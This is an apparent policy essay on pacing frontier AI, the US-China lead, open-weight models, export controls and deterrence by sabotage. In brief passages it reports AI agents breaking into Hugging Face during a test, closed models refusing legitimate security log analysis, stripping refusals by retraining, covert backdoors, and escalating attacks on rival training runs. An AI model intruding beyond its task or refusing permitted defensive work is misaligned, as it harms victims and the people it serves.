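In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces their letter, in which they complain of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked for the ability to slow down later and took no position on doing so now.

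Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also made him fear that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

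He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

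His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
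3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, allowing for how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step only makes promises easier to check. The second slows development, and Amodei accepts that this would shrink the democracies' lead. Qian quotes his warning that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Amodei considers that a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. To demonstrate it, Amodei would have to explain which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

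His plan requires an extra year or two, but the estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at two to nine months. To get that time, he needs a bigger lead, Chinese cooperation, or for China to slow down when the United States does.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over improving AI. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to thezvi's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports the three chip measures proposed for the annual defence bill. thezvi thinks the American lead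 is larger than Amodei suggests, but also reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed greater caution, according to Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'*, while Trump refused to slow down and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

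### Holding models back

"Slowing down" can refer to two different measures, which ChinaTalk distinguished in December 2026. A government could restrict what goes into research, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it or by limiting the use of AI to automate it. Or it could let companies build as fast as they like but make them test each model for longer before release. Only the first slows development, since the second lets capabilities inside the companies keep growing at full speed.

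Some argue that China would slow down too, because Chinese developers gain so much from following American companies. According to ChinaTalk, they benefit from distillation, cheaper training data, and methods that American companies have already paid to test. It estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

If American companies held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the market might hardly change. The unreleased American models would keep improving in the meantime, and the gap counting those models might even widen.

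This protection has a limit. If Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind with nothing to copy, delays much longer than a year would make a Chinese model the best one on the market. American companies would lose some sales long before that, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

Delaying release for longer also does little to prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The unreleased model would also be a more valuable target for spies, because nobody outside the company could yet learn from it by asking it questions.

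### Limiting the research itself

A cap on research shrinks the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect it to eliminate the lead. One reason is that each improvement in AI takes several times as much compute as the one before, so losing a large share of compute sets a company back less than it seems. As a rough rule, doubling compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, so a company that gave up half its compute would fall back 3.25 months, and one that gave up three-quarters would fall back 6.5 months.

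Those figures assume a cap that lets research compute grow along with the company's total. A fixed cap would shrink the American lead much more, because Chinese compute would keep growing. Under the same rule, the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months every time China doubled its compute.

The other reason is that Chinese developers have less to copy when American developers slow down. ChinaTalk relies on IFP's estimate that distillation halves what would otherwise be a 13-month lead. Suppose copying always halves the lead, whatever its size. If a slowdown sets American developers back by *s* months, their lead is then (13 − *s*)/2 months, rather than the 6.5 − *s* months that simple subtraction would give. The table also shows what would happen if the United States had first stopped the copying. A minus sign means China is ahead.

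| American progress given up | Lead if China's pace is unaffected | Lead if copying takes back half | Lead if copying has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 12 months | −5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 24 months | −17.5 | −11 | −11 |

(In the last row China is ahead and has nothing left to copy, so the last two columns are the same.)

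On these assumptions, the United States could give up six months of progress and still lead, but a full year would use up nearly all of its lead. Amodei's second year would put China ahead in every column. Stopping the copying first would help a great deal with a short slowdown, but Chinese developers would then no longer slow down when American ones did. The claim that the new defences against distillation have worked therefore contradicts the claim that China will slow down because it depends on distillation.

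Some people who want to beat China also believe that Chinese AI progress depends on American models. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently that a cycle of distillation and release explains the lag better than independent invention. The consistency is weak evidence, since a steady difference in compute could also produce it. In *America First*, mtslive starts from a similar premise but draws the opposite policy lesson. If public American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would not necessarily take the lead, though mtslive calls this speculation.

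### Research speed and spare compute

Parrack argued in October 2026 that America could slow down without losing its lead even if China copied nothing. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Because running more experiments at once helps less and less, he estimates that this advantage makes research only about 1.9 times faster, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

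The American company has 3.5 times as much compute as the Chinese one, so it could match its rival's research speed with about 29 percent of its compute and use the other 71 percent for safety work, security and customers. If it put 57 percent into research, it would have twice the Chinese company's research compute and, by the square-root rule, work about 1.4 times as fast.

The figure of 1.9 assumes "equal capability", meaning that both companies have equally good AI to help with the research. It should be an underestimate while the American company is ahead and has better AI, but it would be too high if that company fell behind. The method of slowing down matters too. A limit on research compute fits the argument well, but a speed limit on automated AI research, which Amodei also wants, would restrict the use of compute that is supposed to make American research faster, and Chinese companies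 would face no such limit.

Matching a rival's speed also preserves a lead only if earlier research keeps its value. Discoveries about how to train models keep theirs, but if a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, a company that cut its compute to the Chinese level would eventually have models no better than Chinese ones. In practice, discoveries and compute both matter, so a company that used only 29 percent of its compute for research would probably lose some of its lead.

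A company doing research 1.9 times as fast should pull ahead by nearly 11 months every year, yet the gap has averaged about seven months since 2023. Copying may have cancelled out the difference, or compute may have mattered less to research speed before AI could do much of the research. The second explanation would fit Parrack's view that compute matters more as AI improves. The 1.9 figure is an estimate about automated research that nobody has yet been able to check.

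He also argues that America could slow down without losing its lead because going too fast causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might therefore slow overall progress only a little, if it does prevent such failures.

The United States as a whole also has about nine times China's compute, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers if both countries' AI were equally good. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. That would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. This would protect the United States well if it lost a small lead, but much less well if Chinese AI became good enough to find weaknesses that the defenders couldn't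 see.

### Safety rules that cost a few days

Most safety rules that American legislators have considered would slow research far less than Amodei's plan would. The blogger Scott Alexander worked out their cost in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

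Alexander guessed that such tests would cost a company about $25 million, or at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the next big training run to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates wanted next, such as outside audits and location checks for chips. At about 2 percent in total, if America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

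By the 3.25-month rule, the difference is about three days. If Alexander's estimate was ten times too low and the rules added 10 percent to costs, they would shorten the lead by about two weeks. Chips matter much more. He cites projections for 2026 in which the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Going from ten times to twice as much would shorten the lead by more than seven months. Alexander therefore finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules cite the race with China but also want to sell it chips. He names David Sacks as one of them.

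He thinks safety rules might even help America stay ahead. Rules that protect model weights from a rogue AI also protect them from Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much harsher ones. He expects China to compete mainly by putting AI to use, so he worries more about laws such as Colorado's, which would make schools, hospitals and small businesses assess their AI for discrimination every year.

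Alexander's estimates are good evidence against assuming that every safety rule significantly helps China, but they provide little evidence about deliberate pacing, which is meant to slow development. He acknowledges that fear of falling behind could become a relevant objection if future rules slowed American AI substantially, especially once China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

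### If China needs America less

The argument that China would slow down too fails if Chinese developers can make most of their progress on their own. Qian examines the resources that might let them do so, and doubts that any would change much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but chips are the scarcer input. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Both countries' models are trained mostly on the same internet data.

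Epoch AI suggests another way a follower could get ahead. Discoveries spread from companies with a lot of compute to those with less, through gossip, job changes and published information. A follower that learns of them this way could spend the money it saves on its own innovations, and these could take it past the leader.

The most important number here is the ratio of compute held by leading American companies to that held by leading Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's 13-month figure depends on a ratio of 16 to one, while Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one would explain the present lead without any copying. If his ratio is right, an American slowdown would barely affect China's pace. Adding the two arguments together therefore means assuming a large ratio for one and a small ratio for the other.

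### If the chip advantage shrinks

Parrack also considers what would happen if China put all its compute into one project and the United States couldn't do the same. With American compute at nine times China's, a company with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more compute than all of China. A company with a fifth would have 1.8 times China's compute and would need about 56 percent of its own to match the Chinese project. A company with less than a ninth would have less compute than the Chinese project even without slowing down.

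China could probably manage one such project, since the chip controls limit its AI industry as a whole more than they limit any single training run. But the project would take chips away from every other Chinese AI company and their customers, which would work against the government's main goal of putting AI in the country's factories.

The chip controls might also fail. If an American company's advantage fell from 3.5 times its rival's compute to 1.5 times, it would need two-thirds of its compute to match that rival, and at parity it would have none to spare. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, to remain behind through 2027 and 2028, which it considers the crucial years, but it warns about the effects of continued poor enforcement. Anthropic expects China to be close to the frontier by 2028 if Washington loosens the controls or fails to tighten them. A slowdown would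 therefore be safer in the next few years than in the 2030s, and safer still if Washington first closed the remaining gaps in the controls.

### If a small mistake becomes a large one

The hardest objection to answer is that AI may soon speed up AI research. If progress becomes ten times faster, and the United States has slowed down so much that China reaches that point a month earlier, China's one-month lead will equal ten months of progress at today's pace. The United States could easily misjudge its lead by a month, since estimates of it differ by as much as seven.

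America could try to catch up by going back to full speed, since it would still have its chips after pacing. On Parrack's figure, a company that had fallen three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But that figure is based on the assumption that both sides have equally good AI, and in this case the Chinese company's AI would be better and improving faster. America would catch up only if its extra compute outweighed that difference.

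This is a strong argument against a long slowdown close to full automation, especially if nobody knows what Chinese developers have built in private. It is much weaker against a few weeks of testing now. Racing would still be dangerous, because the same speed-up makes loss of control more likely. Amodei wants speed limits for that reason, so he wants to slow down at the point where misjudging the lead would do the most harm.

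In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan propose that the government prepare now to slow automated AI research later if necessary, through steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. The United States would then avoid giving up part of its lead for a risk that may not materialise. But the government would need enough warning to slow the research in time, and Amodei thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development.

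## Whether to publish, guard or ban model weights

How long the United States could safely slow down depends partly on how much Chinese developers can take from American ones, and models are easiest to take when their weights are online. Worry about China could therefore be a reason to keep weights secret, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks it is a reason for American companies to publish them, so that the world doesn't come to rely on Chinese models. Some officials would rather restrict foreigners' access to American models, or Americans' access to Chinese ones. In the summer of 2026 the government tried the first and reportedly considered the second.

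They disagree partly because they expect different contests. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, having the best model matters far more than whose older models Brazilian banks use. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, the banks' choice matters more. Publishing weights spreads American AI but also gives the model to China, so it looks much better to someone who expects a long commercial rivalry than to someone who expects a short race.

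### Zuckerberg's reasons for publishing

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. In a 2024 essay Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune (2025) reported, because it would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. (People in this debate often say "open source" when only the weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code.)

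He also argued that keeping models closed would mainly deprive American start-ups and universities of them. He expected China to get hold of the best closed models anyway, because a model fits on a small drive, Chinese spies are skilled and AI companies have weak security.

The premise has held up fairly well, judging by IFP's assessment of the companies' security. But publishing a model still gives China more than theft would. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Chinese spies have a 60 percent chance of stealing a closed model within six months. Publishing the model gives it to China for certain, and on the first day. It also gives the model to every criminal group, whereas a government that had stolen it would have good reason not to share it. Zuckerberg's argument works best for a model no better than China's own, because China then gains little from it.

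In July 2025 he became more cautious and wrote that Meta would have to choose carefully what it opened. The company mixed open and closed releases for about a year. On 10 August 2026, he published a 6,500-word essay in favour of openness (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that the United States should lead in open models as well as closed ones. He wants the US government to keep its chip controls, loosen the restrictions on training data that he thinks hold back American developers, and avoid delaying American releases by even a month. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". This is hard to reconcile with publishing the best American models, since Chinese developers could download them and eliminate that advantage. He also defends distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn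 from what they can observe. That principle would benefit Alibaba and Moonshot as well as American developers of open models.

Meta's releases look like a compromise. On the day the essay appeared, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops. In October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which was given extra safety training because its weights would be public, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the best open-weight model from the United States, which suggests some Chinese models were still better. If so, China gained little from the release, but users elsewhere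 also had less reason to choose it.

People who stress adoption care most about winning those users. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they build on one that someone else has published. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. On this view, restricting American open models would not slow China and would lead more of the world to use Chinese ones.

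Downloads are a poor measure of influence, however, as Just Security concedes. A start-up can replace one downloaded model with another far more easily than a telephone company can replace its Huawei masts. Switching becomes harder once the start-up has adapted the model to its own language and data, so early adoption probably brings some lasting influence.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

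On 24 July 2026 about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. The signatories don't mention China, but they warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They argue that open weights let small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. They also fear that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

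Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes, while companies that sell access to closed models may lose customers to free ones. Anthropic didn't sign, but Google and OpenAI did, even though they keep their best models closed. The letter didn't oblige them to publish anything.

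Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. That fear applies whether or not the weights are public. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

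His second fear is misuse, and here he does think open weights are riskier. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies. This takes little money or effort compared with the original training. The company behind a closed model can also watch for suspicious requests, block accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The letter's signatories concede that a developer permanently loses control of weights it publishes.

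Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it for an innocent purpose. Licences offer little protection either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its earlier models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The practical difference between Amodei and the signatories is smaller than their public quarrel suggests. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while he wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Since nobody can recall released weights after a harm, testing before release makes more sense for dangers that could be very large. A useful test would also have to treat the two kinds of model differently, examining an open-weight model with its refusals stripped out because that is how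 a criminal would use it.

### Whether openness favours defenders

The signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Which side benefits more may differ between computer security and biology.

A software company can run a model over its own code, find a flaw and send every customer a fix. An attacker with the same model can look for the same flaw. Suppose both find it on the same day, the company issues a fix seven days later, and a hospital takes another 60 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 67 days, and a better model might shorten only the first seven. Equal access to the model therefore helps a cloud company that updates its machines every night much more than a hospital with old equipment.

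Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He may be right, but that wouldn't protect the hospital in the meantime. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets access. This is a good idea, but in proposing it he in effect concedes that defenders do better with a head start than with equal access.

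Anthropic gave selected organisations such a head start with Mythos Preview, but this left out most of the organisations attackers might target. The Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, combined a head start with openness. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

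There is some evidence of harm. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Nobody seems to have counted the attacks that open models helped to prevent, and some of those hackers would have succeeded without DeepSeek. For cyber capabilities, publishing after a delay looks better than publishing at once or never publishing, but the case for delay rests more on reasoning than on data.

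Openness is much harder to defend in biology. Unlike a software repair, a vaccine needs factories to make every dose and people to inject it. Amodei fears that a capable model could help an attacker to weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. That programme was a little faster than he implies, since regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the pandemic's start. But immunising most of the world took much longer, and giving more people a model's weights would not have increased manufacturing capacity.

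Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. Both measures would help, but the past record is weaker evidence than he suggests. A shortage of skilled people may partly explain why such cases are rare, and a model that supplied the skill would remove that obstacle.

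He also says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can do this if it has kept its weights private, but if it has published them, it can change only its next model and not the copies already on thousands of computers. The first harmful example could also be an epidemic. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

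A developer could instead leave the dangerous ability out of the published model. In November Tencent released its Hy4 model after reducing its offensive cyber functions, according to Ding and Anderson, and Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. An ability the model lacks is harder to restore than one it has been trained not to use. But the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine.

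### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

The July letter was partly a response to events in Washington after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and turned down a job at Apple before going home to Beijing, according to Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a policy institute.

Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models at coding and cost much less. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the price per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) as $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Fable 5. A company that generated a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable 5, $15,000 for Kimi K3 or $870 for DeepSeek V4. American companies, including the coding start-up Cursor, were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

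Accounts differ on what the White House considered. Rostoum describes a proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models outright. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Axios, describes a milder measure that would have required American companies that used Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach. The administration was also divided. David Sacks had publicly championed open weights, while another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

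The restrictions were reportedly motivated in part by fear that China could use the models for surveillance. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the idea of a back door a misconception, because users download the models and can add their own guardrails. This is a good answer to the fear that a model will send data to Beijing, since a company can run it on computers with no outside connection, but it is less convincing about subtler sabotage. Engineers can't yet inspect trillions of weights and rule out that a developer trained the model to write insecure code in certain circumstances. That risk is more serious for a bank than for a novelist, so it is a better reason to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems than to ban them generally.

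The White House also reportedly feared for the survival of American AI companies. For someone who believes in a race to superintelligence, this is probably the best argument for a ban. American developers pay for much of their research with money from customers, and if Moonshot copied part of its model from theirs, it could undercut them because it avoided some of the development cost. Governments stop counterfeit goods at the border for similar reasons.

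But a ban would protect that revenue only inside the United States. American businesses would pay more for AI while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models, and the country would lose some of the benefits of adoption. Moonshot also earns nothing when an American company downloads the weights and runs them itself, so a ban would be a weak punishment for distillation, and sanctions against Moonshot would be more precise.

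Amodei fears the Chinese army's use of AI and biological attacks, and he opposes a ban because it would address neither. The Chinese army would keep its models, and people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His opposition deserves some weight because Anthropic would have gained customers from a ban, although he was also answering an accusation that had embarrassed the company. Huang had a financial interest in avoiding a ban, which he more or less acknowledged when he said that more use of AI means more sales of Nvidia computers. Rostoum calls the ban "genuinely indefensible". Zuckerberg thinks restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI and that it would be better to make American open models the best in the world.

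No ban appears to have followed by early December 2026. Washington has gone further with the measures Amodei prefers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November rule on renting chips abroad. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Action against distillation has mostly been accusations and threats of sanctions, and the safety tests Amodei wants to make mandatory remain largely voluntary.

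### What a ban would have done to Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for anyone who wants to ban Chinese models. Axios reports that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to help the company analyse the records of the break-in. A request to explain how a piece of attack code works looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker. Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run on its own computers, and relied on a Chinese one. A ban would have taken away a tool that was helping an American company understand an attack by American AI agents.

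Supporters of a ban could answer that clumsy filters caused the problem. Closed-model companies could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, as Anthropic already does for some organisations. But a security team doesn't know when it will need approval, and it may not have days to wait during an attack. A good American open-weight model would also have worked. Meta released one, Muse Spark Open, three months after the break-in.

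The episode is weaker evidence for openness in general. The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would help an attacker in the same way, and models can do more dangerous things than read logs. But keeping weights closed didn't prevent the attack either, since the agents behind it ran on OpenAI's closed models. The case does support a rule that leaves defenders free to use whatever model works, at least until there is an American one of similar quality.

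### Keeping foreigners off Mythos and Fable

The government can also control who uses a closed model. For about two and a half weeks in June 2026, it tried to do so by nationality. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not an American national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

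The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by suspending both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

The directive did show one advantage of closed weights. If someone had found a way to make Fable attack power stations, Anthropic could have switched it off within a day, but Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3. That is a good reason for a government to want the power to suspend a model in an emergency.

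But nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. Under the directive, an American criminal could have kept using the models, while a security engineer at a German bank could not. Chinese resellers already disguise where their customers are, so the users Washington feared most were also the most practised at evading such rules.

Some of the harm fell on allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Foreign safety institutes also lost the chance to study the models.

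The events of June gave foreign ministries and hospitals a reason to choose open-weight models. Washington could cut off an American closed model overnight, but neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on a hospital's own servers. An official who wants the world to use American AI should count that against every sudden restriction, even a brief one.

The government has since relied more on requests than on orders. An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to submit models for 30 days of testing before release, and OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Anthropic promised to show future models to federal testers early and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Requests are more flexible than a ban by nationality, but they leave foreign customers unsure which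 model they may lose next.

The United States also gave up its one formal plan to control the export of weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in November 2026. By then China had drafted its own rule, which used one of the same thresholds.

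### Whether China will keep publishing

Chinese companies publish weights mainly because it is good for business. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they reached the frontier after the Americans and used openness to win trust, recognition and users abroad, though this reduced their revenue. A foreign company that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The chip shortage probably makes publishing weights more attractive, because a company like Moonshot doesn't need chips to serve customers who use their own.

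The Chinese government gains influence when its companies publish model weights, but it has begun to worry about what they are giving away. In early July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later Xi called for open source at the Shanghai conference, and many people thought this settled the question.

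Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought they were reading too much into one line. Xi presented four views on AI. The first was about openness, but the second was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

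On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies should need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of their most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would qualify by crossing any one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations of training compute | None released; the largest used about a fifth of this |
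| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| A place in the global top 10 for performance, usage, safety or another measure | Depends on whose ranking officials use |

The compute threshold comes from Biden's rule, and a chip shortage keeps Chinese developers below it for now. The parameter limit will matter sooner, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid that limit by building a slightly smaller model, but a very good small model might still rank in the top 10.

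The draft would, however, exempt technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The ministry has also promised quick procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. It is still unclear whether putting a new model's weights online for the first time would need a licence. ChinaTalk assumes it might, since it sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final. In the meantime, exporters must register covered technology before sending it abroad, which will show officials how much is leaving the country.

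The ministry's stated reason is that criminals or hostile groups could use the models to attack critical infrastructure, a fear American officials share. Protecting Chinese technology from foreign competitors is a likely second motive, because the same proposal covers solar panels and gene therapy. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing isn't cutting off its open models now but wants to show that it can.

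Companies had begun to change how they release models before any final rule. By mid-November Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba had unveiled its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

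If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing their best models, the release of Chinese weights would no longer count as evidence that China isn't racing. The ban would not prove that China is racing, since most American developers keep their weights closed for commercial reasons. Businesses that depend on Chinese models would keep the copies they already had, but those would soon be out of date because frontier models improve every few months. Meta would then have a much better chance of supplying replacements, if it were willing to publish a model as good as Muse Wonder.

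## Deterrence and agreement as alternatives to racing

Controls on model weights affect how closely China can follow the United States, but they don't stop either country from trying to build superintelligence. To prevent that, critics of racing suggest that each government could threaten to wreck the other's project, or that both could accept limits and check each other's compliance. The approaches overlap, because an agreement needs some penalty for cheating and a threat works better when each side can see what the other is doing.

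### Threatening to wreck the project

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could finish a machine capable of disarming it. If every government expects this, each has less reason to seek sole control of superintelligence, because the attempt would have little chance of success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

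MAIM is named in imitation of mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it is complete rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can work even if the victim never finds out who ruined its training run. It needs to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

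A government would start with small, secret attacks, such as tampering with a training run. If those failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the best chips for months or years.

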